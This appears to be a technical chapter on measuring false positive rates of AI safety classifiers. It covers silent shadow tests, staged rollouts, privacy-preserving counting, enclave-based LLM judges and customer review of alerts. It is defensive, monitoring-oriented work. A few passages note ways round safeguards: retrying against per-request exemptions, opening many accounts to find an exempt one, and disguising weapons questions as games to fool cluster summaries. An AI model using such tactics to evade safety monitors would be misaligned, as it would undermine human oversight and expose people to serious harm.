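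An alarm triggered by any statistically significant change in topic shares would go off all the time. With a million requests a day, a rise in life science from 0.50% to 0.55% is far outside chance variation, yet it would add only 0.0025 percentage points to the FPR. A better alarm would recompute the weighted average with each day's shares and go off when the estimated FPR changes by, say, a fifth. It would go off when a pharmaceutical company signs up, but not during a surge in homework questions.

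Alarms on scores or topics cannot reliably detect a change in the labels alone. When such a change affected 2.5% of cases, even the monitoring in *Available Guardrails* detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### When to estimate again

A developer can update the topic shares daily because it takes little work. Measuring the topic FPRs again requires labeled prompts, so the developer should do it after events that could have changed those rates, such as retraining the classifier or moving its threshold. If the safeguard includes a probe, a new version of the underlying model is also such an event, because the probe reads numbers that the model computes, and those can change even if the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* treats a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or at least halves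 them. Halving them may mean that the probe has also stopped catching attacks.

A new product needs its own proxy prompts before its traffic enters the average, and a new policy needs new labels. When none of these causes explains an alarm, the developer can start with the topic whose share or flag count changed most and test a few hundred fresh prompts from it. Some changes will not trigger any alarm, so it is still worth running a full measurement every few months, with extra prompts from the topics that contribute most of the false positives.

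## Running the classifier silently on live traffic

A developer with a running service can often test a classifier on real requests instead of substitutes, even if nobody is allowed to read them. In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic and the service records its decisions without acting on them, so even a bad classifier doesn't affect users. The test measures the flag rate on real traffic, which gives an upper bound on the false positive rate. It can't show how people will behave once the classifier starts blocking them.

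### How to run a shadow deployment

The developer first fixes the classifier's version, threshold and test dates. If engineers adjust the threshold while watching the counts, the final flag rate is partly their own choice. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent test of a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent system's output. On the first run, one rule misfired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared, a mistake that would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, then ran a 26-day test under a plan they had set before looking at the data, and the monitor raised no alarms. They were right to leave out the first run, because it tested a different version. Still, 26 days without an alarm are consistent with a true rate of alarms on up to about 11% of days.

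Next, the service sends a copy of each request, or of a random sample, to the new classifier. If the classifier also judges responses, it needs copies of those too. A probe has to run inside the model that answers users. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a similar tool for software that routes requests between language models. The tool duplicates a sample of a customer's requests, never returns the responses to these duplicates to the user, and can compare several configurations on the same sample.

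A silent test can still break the service. Cloudflare (2019), a company that protects websites from attack, released new firewall rules in a simulated mode to measure their false positive rates without blocking anyone. One rule used up all the processing power on its machines worldwide, and traffic fell by as much as 82% before engineers switched the rules off about half an hour later. Cloudflare normally released changes to its own employees first, then to free customers and then to a final test group, as Willison (2019) noted in *12th July 2019*, but firewall rules skipped most of these steps so that the company could respond quickly to new vulnerabilities. Even a silent classifier should therefore start on a small share of traffic, with a limit on its computing time. The service also has to count the requests that hit this limit, because they will mostly come from long sessions and leaving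 them out could make the flag rate look too low.

For each request, the service records the decision, the classifier's version, the score in coarse bands, and a few attributes such as product, language and topic. The score bands let the developer calculate the flag rate at other thresholds from the same run. Recording whether the classifier has already flagged something in the session also helps, because false alarms tend to cluster.

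The test should last a whole number of weeks. Suppose the example service receives 1.2 million requests on each weekday and 500,000 on each weekend day, and the classifier flags 0.055% of weekday requests and 0.02% of weekend ones. The full-week rate is 0.05%, but a test from Monday to Friday would overstate it and a weekend test would understate it by more than half. Two to four weeks is a sensible minimum for a service with many business customers, but the test should run longer if school terms or product launches change the traffic.

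If the service already has a classifier, the developer should count the requests that both the old and new versions flag and those that only one flags. Suppose the old version flags 500 requests a day and the new one flags 450, including 300 that the old one also flags. The total falls by only 50, but the new version would allow 200 requests that the old one blocks and block 150 that now go through. Reviewers, if there are any, should look at these 350 first. The comparison is less reliable for a classifier that reads responses, because a request that the old version blocked has no response, or has one from a different model.

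The last step is to enforce the classifier's decisions for a small share of users, then gradually for more. Skipping the silent stage can cause a sudden jump in blocks. GitLab's *Investigate/add alerting for sharp increase in WAF blocks* describes one such jump, which happened after two Cloudflare firewall rules went live in their default mode instead of simulated mode. Some of the blocked traffic came from version control, GitLab's main business.

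### When nobody may read the prompts

In the usual procedure, someone reads the prompts. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode*, a guide to its security tools for AI applications, recommends starting in a mode that stores each full request in encrypted form. The customer decrypts the requests, compares them with their scores and chooses thresholds. They then switch to production rules, which record scores and categories but no prompt text. The log-mode rules have no score thresholds, so Cloudflare expects more false positives if customers use them to block. Their flag rate would therefore be higher than that of the finished rules, so the finished rules need their own silent run.

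A developer that can't read prompts has to skip the review but can still do the counting. The service holds each prompt in memory while it produces the answer, so the classifier can score the prompt and update the counters before the service discards the text. This works even under zero data retention if the customer's contract lets the developer do the extra processing and keep the totals. Backtesting doesn't work under zero data retention because, as ezrules' *Shadow Deployment* explains, it runs on stored events, while a shadow deployment uses traffic as it arrives.

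The developer must decide in advance what to count. If flags aren't counted by language, for example, nobody can work out later how many flagged requests were in German. Like any count of flags, the result is only an upper bound on the FPR and doesn't show which flags were wrong.

### Anthropic's two measurements

Anthropic has published two measurements of its classifiers on real traffic and compared them, even though they measured different things.

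| | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Quantity | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | Share of queries that the classifiers flagged |
| Traffic | About 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | A month of production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

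Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported the first measurement in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the method. An early prototype had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product. They then built a narrower system for chemical weapons and tested it on a random sample of conversations from free and paying users. The sample was stored, so the test was closer to a backtest than a shadow deployment.

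An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic's post about the paper says the increase was not statistically significant, but this reflects an imprecise test and is not evidence that the classifiers had no effect. The error bars treated the refusal rates with and without classifiers as separate proportions. On that basis, a gap of 19 could easily be chance if the model alone refused 1% or more of conversations. Comparing the two systems conversation by conversation would have been more precise. If the classifiers caused exactly 19 extra refusals and the model's own refusals stayed the same, the 95% interval for the increase would be 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero.

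The average also hid large differences between subjects. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Their false positive rate was 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

The second measurement was a true shadow deployment, in which Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Its probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On the example service, this would mean 55,000 escalations and 500 flags a day, so the second stage would clear about 99% of what it received. A month of heavy traffic leaves little random error, but the period included Christmas, when people probably do less laboratory and office work than usual.

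Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals "on harmless queries". The comparison is unsound because the first figure leaves out conversations that the classifiers flagged but the model would have refused anyway, while the second includes such cases. The first figure is also a share of conversations, and the second is a share of queries. If conversations had eight queries each and flags were independent, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect 0.4% of conversations, about the same as the earlier figure.

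A fairer baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from there to 0.05% is about 32%, and even this compares traffic on different models. Their two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one, but they were less robust against attacks and cost more to run.

Neither figure is strictly an FPR, because both samples came from all traffic and neither paper reports labels for the flags. If real attempts to get help with weapons were rare, 0.05% is an upper bound on the second system's FPR for that month's traffic. The 0.38% is not an upper bound, because it omits harmless conversations that both the classifiers and the model would have refused.

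Earlier blocking probably also affected the traffic in the second test. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, the model already had classifiers that blocked content about these weapons. Some attackers and some biologists may have given up or moved to another model before the silent test began, so the new system could have flagged less than it would have on a service without safeguards.

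### What changes once blocking starts

When the classifier flags a request in a silent test, the user still gets an answer and carries on. Once the service enforces the classifier's decisions, the same user may rephrase the request, resend it, leave or stop asking about the subject. Any of these reactions changes the traffic the classifier receives.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often refusals make people leave a conversation. Language models answer partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to compare users who happened to get a refusal with similar users who didn't. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with precise enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no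 clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts would have overstated the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. For Koala-13b, the simple comparison gave a gap of 21 points, while the comparison of similar users gave 3.

Other users try again after a refusal. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users with risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. These were refusals by models, not blocks by classifiers, and the users were mostly enthusiasts, so the figure may not apply to a commercial service. But retries can distort a flag rate. Suppose 60% of flagged requests on the example service lead to a retry, and the classifier flags 80% of the retries. Each original flag then leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 1.9 flags, and the daily count rises from 500 to about 960 without any change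 in the classifier or the users.

Automated agents can have a larger effect. The independent developer yurukusa (2026) describes coding sessions in which one block led to many more, even for a message that just said "ok", because the program resent the whole conversation with every message. This is one developer's account, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that its checks cover everything the model reads. If ten such agents each retried 50 times, they would add 500 flags and double the example service's daily count.

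A silent count can also be too high. Suppose a suspicious file enters a ten-request session at the third request and stays in the conversation. The silent classifier may flag all eight requests from then on, whereas a real block might have made the user leave after the first flagged request. If flagged requests go to a fallback model instead, that model writes the later responses, so a classifier that reads them sees different text than it did in the silent test. Counting only the first flag in each session removes most of this difference, and most of the effect of retries within a session.

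Some reactions take longer to appear. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used language models for mental health support said the models had mistaken their intentions for something risky. They felt frustrated, insulted and surveilled, and some wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. A person who reacts this way may avoid the subject from then on. The false positive count would then fall, even though the classifier was no more accurate and the service was less useful to that person.

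Enforcement can also change the amount of harmful traffic. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. After the moderation system deleted their comments, users broke the rules less often. They also posted less at first, but only the improvement in behavior lasted. If attackers on an AI service reacted the same way, prevalence would fall and a larger share of flags would be false, even with a constant FPR.

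### Staged rollouts and exempted users

A developer can measure these reactions by enforcing the classifier for a random 5% of accounts while it stays silent for the rest. The classifier scores both groups, so the developer can compare their flag rates, retries and sessions per user. If it flags 0.05% of requests in the silent group and 0.09% in the enforced group, but the share of sessions with any flag is the same, the extra flags probably come from retries. Each stage should last a few weeks, because people take time to learn what the classifier blocks.

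The service should randomize by account or, for business customers, by organization. If it instead exempted 1% of individual requests at random, an attacker who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Colleagues who share an account or compare results would also make the difference between the groups less clear.

Once the classifier starts blocking traffic, the developer can exempt a small group of users and keep running it silently on their traffic. Blocked users may retry or leave, which changes the flag rate, and the exempt group lets the developer keep measuring the rate without those effects. In the running example, exempting 1% of users for 30 days would yield about 150 flags, 105 of them false. If the flags are independent, that is enough to measure the group's flag rate to within about 16%.

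The other 45 flagged requests would be harmful, and the service would have answered them. A spam filter's developer could accept 45 unwanted emails to get a good measurement. But a single answer that helps with a nerve agent or a pandemic virus could contribute to many deaths, and the victims would have had no say in the experiment. Anthropic's classifiers for these weapons block a narrow class of information for this reason, and no gain in precision would justify switching them off for randomly chosen users. Attackers could also open many accounts, hoping that one would be exempt.

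Similar concerns limit experiments on less dangerous material. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that exempting some users from moderation leaves up content that may harm others. They instead compared comments that scored just above the deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it. The two groups were similar, but the system was much more likely to delete the first. An AI service could make the same comparison with requests near its own threshold, without exempting anyone. The result would apply only to borderline requests, and with 500 flags a day, collecting enough of them could take months.

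For the most serious harms, a developer can also randomly assign each account to one of two classifiers, both strict enough to be safe. This shows how users react to the difference between the classifiers, but not how they would behave without one. Before loosening a classifier, the developer can run the looser version silently alongside the current one and count how many blocks it would remove.

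Some services exempt users, but choose them by vetting. Anthropic offers approved security users tiers of access, which administrators of business accounts can assign by role. These users can't serve as a control group for everyone else, because they do different work and know they have permission. Their traffic is still useful for finding legitimate security requests that the standard classifier would block.

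### Who cannot use the method

A developer has no live traffic before its first release. A company with an older model can run the new classifier silently on that model's traffic, but a more capable model will attract different users and longer tasks. A probe trained for the new model won't work on the old model's activations. To test the probe, the company would have to run the new model on copies of the requests, which is expensive and may need customers' permission.

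Anyone can download and run an open-weight classifier, so the live traffic belongs to the organizations that install it rather than to its maker. Each organization should run its own silent test because, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* points out, the policy built into an off-the-shelf classifier may differ from that of the organization using it. A hospital and a games company could get very different flag rates from the same classifier. The maker can collect figures from volunteers, but it has no single rate to publish.

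Companies that build products on another developer's model can silently test their own classifiers, but not the model's built-in safeguards, which are already blocking requests when the companies get access. An outside auditor needs the developer to either give it access to the traffic or run the silent test on its behalf. If the auditor relies on the developer's counts, it also needs a way to check that they came from the agreed classifier, threshold and period.

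## Collecting counts and labels without reading prompts

A developer can count flags without reading prompts if the classifier runs on its own machines. The maker of an open-weight classifier has to ask the organizations that installed it for their counts, and a bank may not want to disclose how often its staff trigger a bioweapons filter. Even a developer that can count flags itself may depend on customers to learn how many were wrong. Statistical and cryptographic methods can add up customers' answers without revealing any individual answer, which solves most of the counting problem. Reference labels are harder to get because a person or a model still has to read the prompts.

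### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing subjects. Everyone gives a false answer with a known probability, so no single answer proves anything, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of people for whom the true answer is yes. For a safety classifier, it would work like this:

1. For each request, the user's device or the customer's server records one bit, which is 1 if the classifier flagged the request and 0 if it didn't.
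2. It reports the true bit with probability *p* and the opposite bit otherwise.
3. The developer calculates *r*, the share of reports that are 1, and corrects it for the false reports.

If the true flag rate is *f*, then *r* = *fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*), and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*r* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

The privacy parameter ε sets the probability that a report is true, *p* = *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε). At ε = 1, *p* is 73.1%. A flagged request is only about 2.7 times as likely as an unflagged one to produce a 1, so a single report is weak evidence of whether the request was flagged.

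This protection is expensive when flags are rare. On the example service, about 366 of the 500 flagged requests would produce a 1, along with about 268,807 of the unflagged ones. With no flags at all, the expected total would be 268,941, so the 500 flags raise it by only 231. Chance alone moves the total by about 444. The standard error of the estimated flag rate is

√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1),

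which comes to 0.096% for a million reports, nearly twice the 0.05% rate the developer is trying to measure. On about three days in ten, the estimate would be negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.01% takes about 92 million reports, or three months of the service's traffic.

Weaker privacy makes the estimate much more precise. At ε = 5, a million reports give a standard error of about 0.009%, but a flagged request is 148 times as likely as an unflagged one to produce a 1, which is not much protection.

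Randomized response works much better when the answer is often yes. Suppose the developer already knows which 500 requests the classifier flagged and asks only those users whether their request was harmless. If 70% of the flags are false, the standard error of that share at ε = 1 is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if everyone answered openly. Multiplying the share by the known flag rate gives an FPR of 0.035% with a standard error of about 0.0024%. This estimate is about 40 times as precise as one from a million randomized reports on all requests. But it is only useful if nearly everyone answers honestly, and users whose requests the service has just blocked have an obvious reason to call them harmless.

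### Secure aggregation and noisy totals

Randomized response is inefficient because every report contains its own noise. Adding noise once, to the total, requires far less noise, but then someone has to calculate the total without seeing the individual counts. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that make this possible. In a simple version, each pair of customers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts, so these numbers cancel in the total.

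Suppose banks A, B and C have 3, 5 and 1 flags. Each pair agrees on a random number, which the first bank adds to its count and the second subtracts. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 8. A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, B sends 5 − 40 + 8 = −27, and C sends 1 − 17 − 8 = −24. None of these numbers reveals a bank's count, but they add up to 9, the true total. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and can still work if participants drop out halfway.

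An exact total can still leak information. Cormode and Markov (2023) point out in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* that anyone who knows every input but one can subtract the known inputs from the total to get the last. The usual remedy is differential privacy. Each participant adds a small random amount to its count, chosen so that the sum of these amounts behaves like a single draw of noise.

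At ε = 1, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, whether the total covers three banks or a million phones. The example service's 500 flags might come out as 499 or 502. The noise hardly matters, because the count varies by about 22 from day to day by chance. It adds an error of about 0.00014 percentage points to the flag rate, nearly 700 times smaller than the error from randomized response at the same ε.

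The noise matters for small groups. A developer might divide its flags by subject, language and product into 200 cells. Each request falls into only one cell, so the noise in each cell's count stays at 1.4, which is negligible for a cell with 100 flags a day but not for one with 2. Over a month, the smaller cell would collect about 60 flags, and the noise would still be 1.4 if the developer published a single monthly figure. Adding up 30 noisy daily figures would give noise of about 8.

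Hiding the individual reports also makes mistakes in them harder to find. If a customer's software reports 5,000 flags instead of 5, the developer sees only a strange total and can't tell which customer's report caused it. Each customer's software should therefore reject impossible values before sending them.

### Protecting a user takes more noise

Noise of 1.4 hides whether any one request was flagged, but it is too small to hide the presence of a user with 200 flagged requests, because that user changes the count by 200. To protect users, the developer has to cap the number of flags each user can contribute and scale the noise to that cap.

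Take the earlier example in which one customer caused 200 of the day's flags and 300 other users caused one each. At ε = 1, the choice of cap has these effects:

| Most flags counted per user | Total before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 320 | 28 |
| 67 | 367 | 95 |
| 200 | 500 | 283 |

A low cap leaves out most of the large customer's flags, while a high cap adds so much noise that it obscures the total. The best cap is about 67, which still gives a typical error of about 160 flags on a true count of 500. No cap gives an accurate count here, because an accurate count would reveal whether the large customer was active.

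The developer could instead count the users with at least one flag, of whom there are 301. Each user changes this count by at most one, so the noise is back to 1.4. The count measures how many people the classifier affects, which is often what the developer wants to know, but it can't be converted into a rate per request.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee too. A user who appears in 30 daily counts, each with ε = 1, has a guarantee of only ε = 30 for the month, which is practically none. Splitting a monthly total of ε = 1 evenly across the 30 days would raise the daily noise from 1.4 to 42, even with a cap of one flag per user. A published ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states whether it protects a request, a user or an organization, and for how long.

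### Error rates from scattered data

The same tools can total a classifier's errors if the participants have labels. Cormode and Markov, both at Meta, showed how to do this for the standard measures of classifier quality. Each participant runs the classifier on its own labeled examples and counts how many scores fall in each half of the range from 0 to 1, each quarter, each eighth and so on. The server uses the combined counts to find boundaries that divide the examples into *B* buckets of equal size. It then collects one histogram of scores for the positive examples and another for the negative ones, which here would be harmful and harmless prompts. The FPR is the share of the harmless histogram above the threshold, and the TPR is the share of the harmful histogram above it.

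They prove how the error shrinks as the number of participants *M* grows, counting one example for each. Cormode and Markov (2022), the preprint of the same paper, summarizes the results for precision, recall (the TPR) and accuracy:

| Privacy method | Error at a fixed threshold | Error when the threshold can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | None | 1/*B* |
| Noise on the total | 1/(ε*M*) | 1/(ε*M*)^(2/3) |
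| Noise on every report | 1/(ε√*M*) | 1/(ε^(2/3) *M*^(1/3)) |

These expressions leave out constant factors. In practice, Cormode and Markov consider 100 buckets or fewer enough for very accurate results. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that good accuracy requires several thousand participants, down from 10,000 in the preprint. It doesn't matter how the examples are divided among the participants, so the method works even if one customer holds most of the harmful prompts.

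That advice needs adjusting for safety classifiers, which have much lower error rates. With 100 buckets holding equal numbers of requests, the top bucket on the example service would contain 10,000 requests, including all 500 flagged ones. From the histogram alone, the developer could tell only that the flag rate was between 0 and 1%. A developer with a fixed threshold should put a bucket boundary at that threshold, or skip the histogram and count the harmful and harmless requests among those flagged and those not flagged. A developer comparing possible thresholds needs many narrow buckets near the top of the range and very few elsewhere.

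The simplified error bounds also assume that neither class is very rare. When only 200 requests in a million are harmful, the errors have to be calculated from the counts. At ε = 1, noise of 1.4 on the 350 wrong flags and on the 150 correct ones changes the share of flags that are wrong by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding noise to the totals therefore still works, but adding it to every report would swamp both counts.

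Error rates need this protection as much as prompts do. Cormode and Markov note that revealing whether a prediction was correct can reveal the private label, and they cite Matthews and Harel, who partly recovered sensitive data from a published curve of true positive rates against false positive rates.

Labels are harder to collect than counts. For many commercial classifiers, users' behavior supplies the labels, such as whether someone clicks on a recommended link. No comparable signal exists for harmfulness. A person who rephrases a blocked request may be a frustrated student or a persistent attacker, and neither the flag nor the retry shows which.

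### A judge inside a secure enclave

One way to label prompts without people reading them is to run a language model in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that can prove which code it runs and hides the data from its operator. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that runs a model in such enclaves and releases only totals with noise added.

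A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it and the privacy parameters they must use. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Inside an enclave, Google's open-weight model Gemma sorts uploads into categories one at a time, and the software resets the model's working memory between uploads. Another program then counts the uploads in each category and adds noise to the counts. Google has used the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app without its analysts seeing any transcripts.

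Cheu and colleagues don't report using it to check a safety classifier, but adapting it would take only a small change. The uploads would be flagged prompts, and the model would serve as an LLM judge, labeling each prompt harmful or harmless under the written policy. On the example service, it would have to process only 500 prompts a day. The judge's mistakes would distort the count far more than the noise would. If it labeled one in ten of the harmless prompts harmful, the count of wrong flags would be 315 instead of 350. That error is 25 times the noise, so the developer would have to correct the count using prompts that people had labeled.

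The production version used a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. A model of that size can recognize that a recording is about cooking, but it probably can't decide whether a virology question is acceptable when experts disagree about where the limit should be. Google planned to add support for models of more than 20 billion parameters.

The privacy rules also limit how many times the system can use each upload. In an example Cheu and colleagues give, the limit is one. If the judge's instructions turn out to be ambiguous, or the policy later changes, the developer can't have the same prompts labeled again. The developer should therefore test the instructions on proxy prompts first and hold back some uploads for a second attempt.

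The guarantee covers a single upload, although Google planned to let customers of the system protect all of a user's data over a period such as a week. The system sets its caps automatically by privately estimating roughly the 83rd percentile of what each protected unit contributes. This would suit most statistics but not false alarms, which are concentrated in a few accounts. In the example with one customer responsible for 200 flags, 300 of the 301 flagged users have only one flag each, so the system would probably set the cap at one and lose 199 of the 500 flags.

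Outsiders can verify much of the system. Google publishes the source code, and a public log records which programs have approval to handle the data. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that information may still leak through the timing of the programs or the length of encrypted files, and they assume that the hardware manufacturer isn't colluding with Google. But the policy attached to each upload needn't specify the model's instructions, because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them. An auditor could therefore confirm that the system added the noise and still not know what question the model had answered.

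Recorder's transcripts start out on the user's phone, but a cloud AI service has to process a prompt to answer it, so an enclave there mainly prevents staff from reading the prompt later. Under zero data retention, the judge would also have to finish before the service discards the prompt.

### Clusters of conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) provides more detail than a table of counts, but has no formal privacy guarantee. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts can then see that many people asked about tax forms, for example, without opening any of the conversations.

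Anthropic has used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers by looking for clusters that seemed harmless but had many flags. One classifier had flagged some job seekers' requests for advice on their own résumés because résumés contain personal information. Classifiers had also mistaken questions about network security and web scraping for attempted hacking, and had flagged discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic also used Clio to find harmful requests that the classifiers had missed, including requests for translation.

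Such clusters can also give a lower bound on the FPR. If everything in a cluster is harmless, every flag in it is a false positive, and nobody has to read the individual conversations to label them. Suppose the example service has 15,000 flags in a month, and 6,000 of them are in plainly harmless clusters. Then at least 40% of the flags were false positives, and the FPR was at least 0.02%. The flag count still gives an upper bound of 0.05%, which is 2.5 times the lower bound.

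The floor is reliable only if the cluster descriptions are accurate. An attacker may disguise a question about explosives as part of a game, and the summary may leave out the one sentence that shows this. Dropping small clusters also removes some of the most specialized false alarms, such as those from a single toxicology laboratory. *Urania*, a similar system that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built with a differential privacy guarantee, has the same drawback.

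### Review by the customer

Anthropic relies on customers to review their own prompts in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system it announced with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons. It sends any flags straight to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and dismiss false positives.

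Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of which operate under rules about who may see legal or medical material. That control creates work for the customer, who now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes.

A customer that reviews every alert from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can calculate what share of them are false. This doesn't give the FPR of Fable's blocking classifiers, which are separate. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, and turning it on doesn't change how the model behaves. Its false alerts waste security analysts' time rather than interrupting users, as false blocks do. An FPR for these alerts also has no obvious denominator, because a pattern can span many sessions, so false alerts per thousand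 users per month would probably be a more useful measure. To measure false blocks, the customer would also have to log blocks, which it can do because the API gives a reason when it blocks a request.

Anthropic itself may get very little information. It operates the detection software, so it could count alerts, but its announcement does not mention doing so. It would learn how many alerts were wrong only if customers reported back.

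Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. The sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, gives broad availability that fall as a goal. Anthropic does not appear to have announced since then that it met this goal.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026, while Anthropic still required 30 days' data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's system also looks for misuse across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. Customers can choose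 to share the content if they want to appeal.

OpenAI can calculate alert rates from categories and severities, which gives an upper limit on the rate of false alerts. Successful appeals give a lower limit. Suppose the system raises 500 alerts in a month, customers appeal 40, and OpenAI accepts 30 of the appeals and rejects 10. At least 30 alerts were wrong and at least 10 were right, so between 6% and 98% of the alerts were false. The range is wide because most customers have little reason to appeal an alert that led to no action, and appealing means giving up some of the privacy they signed up for. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, includes appeals and software updates among the challenges of such systems.

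The rule that OpenAI staff don't see flagged content has one exception. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under zero data retention, it keeps for manual review any images that its classifier flags as possible abuse material. The reviewers can count the classifier's wrong flags, and that count and the number of images scanned are enough to estimate its FPR.

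OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of the rollout for September. Until then, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted, the technical details weren't public. The developer documentation from OpenAI now refers to the white paper and lists Private Safety Processing among its data settings. It describes three arrangements that differ in what OpenAI could measure:

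| OpenAI setting | What happens to the content | What OpenAI could estimate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Stays in storage the customer controls | Alert rates by category and severity |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI stores it encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it | An FPR based on an LLM judge's labels |
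| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it | The false share of flags, for the customers concerned |

Private Retention is the most promising of the three for measurement. Under this setting, OpenAI's policy for at least two of its APIs allows it to keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. An LLM judge could label the flagged prompts to estimate the FPR, and label the sample to look for harmful requests the classifier missed. OpenAI doesn't say that it uses the data this way.

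Safety Retention allows human labeling, but OpenAI reserves it for specific customers when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. If those customers send more harmful requests than others, a smaller share of their flags will be false, so OpenAI shouldn't use that share as an estimate for the whole service.

### What customers would have to report

Under both companies' most private settings, only customers can supply the missing labels, and neither company's announcement includes a plan for collecting them. For each period and classifier version, customers could send a short report with the number of requests, the number flagged, and the number of flags their reviewers judged harmless, broken down by subject. Secure aggregation could add up these figures across customers without showing the developer any one customer's figures.

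Reviewers would need to know which standard to apply. A bank's security team will clear a flag on an authorized penetration tester, even if the flag is correct under the developer's policy. The form should therefore have one question about whether the policy allows the content and another about whether the employee had permission to do the work.

Not every customer will report. Suppose those that do account for 60% of the example service's flags and find that 70% of those flags were wrong. The other 40% of flags could all be correct or all be false alarms, so between 42% and 82% of all flags are false, and the FPR is between 0.021% and 0.041%. The overall share would be 70% if the other customers' flags were wrong equally often, but it may be lower because customers with many false alarms have more reason to report.

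A developer could instead require reporting in its contracts and ask customers to do less work. If 40 customers each labeled 50 randomly chosen flags a month, the developer would get 2,000 labels a month. It could then estimate the overall share of flags that are false by weighting each customer's result by its number of flags. If customers had similar numbers of flags and the labels were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Clusters of similar flags would make it wider. The software should choose the 50 flags, since customers who pick their own will tend to send the ones that annoyed them most.

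Forty customers are too few for a guarantee that hides each organization completely. If they had 5,000 false alarms between them and the largest had 1,000, hiding that customer at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Protecting single requests would require a standard deviation of only 1.4. Most customers would probably accept that together with secure aggregation, since they mainly want to keep their prompts private.

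## Deciding which flags were wrong when reviewers are imperfect

To turn a flag rate into a false positive rate, a developer needs to know what share of the flags were wrong. A few hundred labeled flags are enough to estimate that share. The labels can come from a customer's security team or from a language model running where no human can see the prompts. Either way, they will contain mistakes. People disagree about borderline requests, and a language model can mislabel enough flags to move the estimate by ten percentage points or more.

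### Labeling flags instead of traffic

The FPR follows from the false share of flags:

FPR = false share of flags × flag rate / (1 − prevalence).

The division has little effect when harmful requests are rare. Even if 1% of requests were harmful, skipping the division would make the result only 1% too low. In the running example, the FPR is 70% × 0.05%, or 0.035%.

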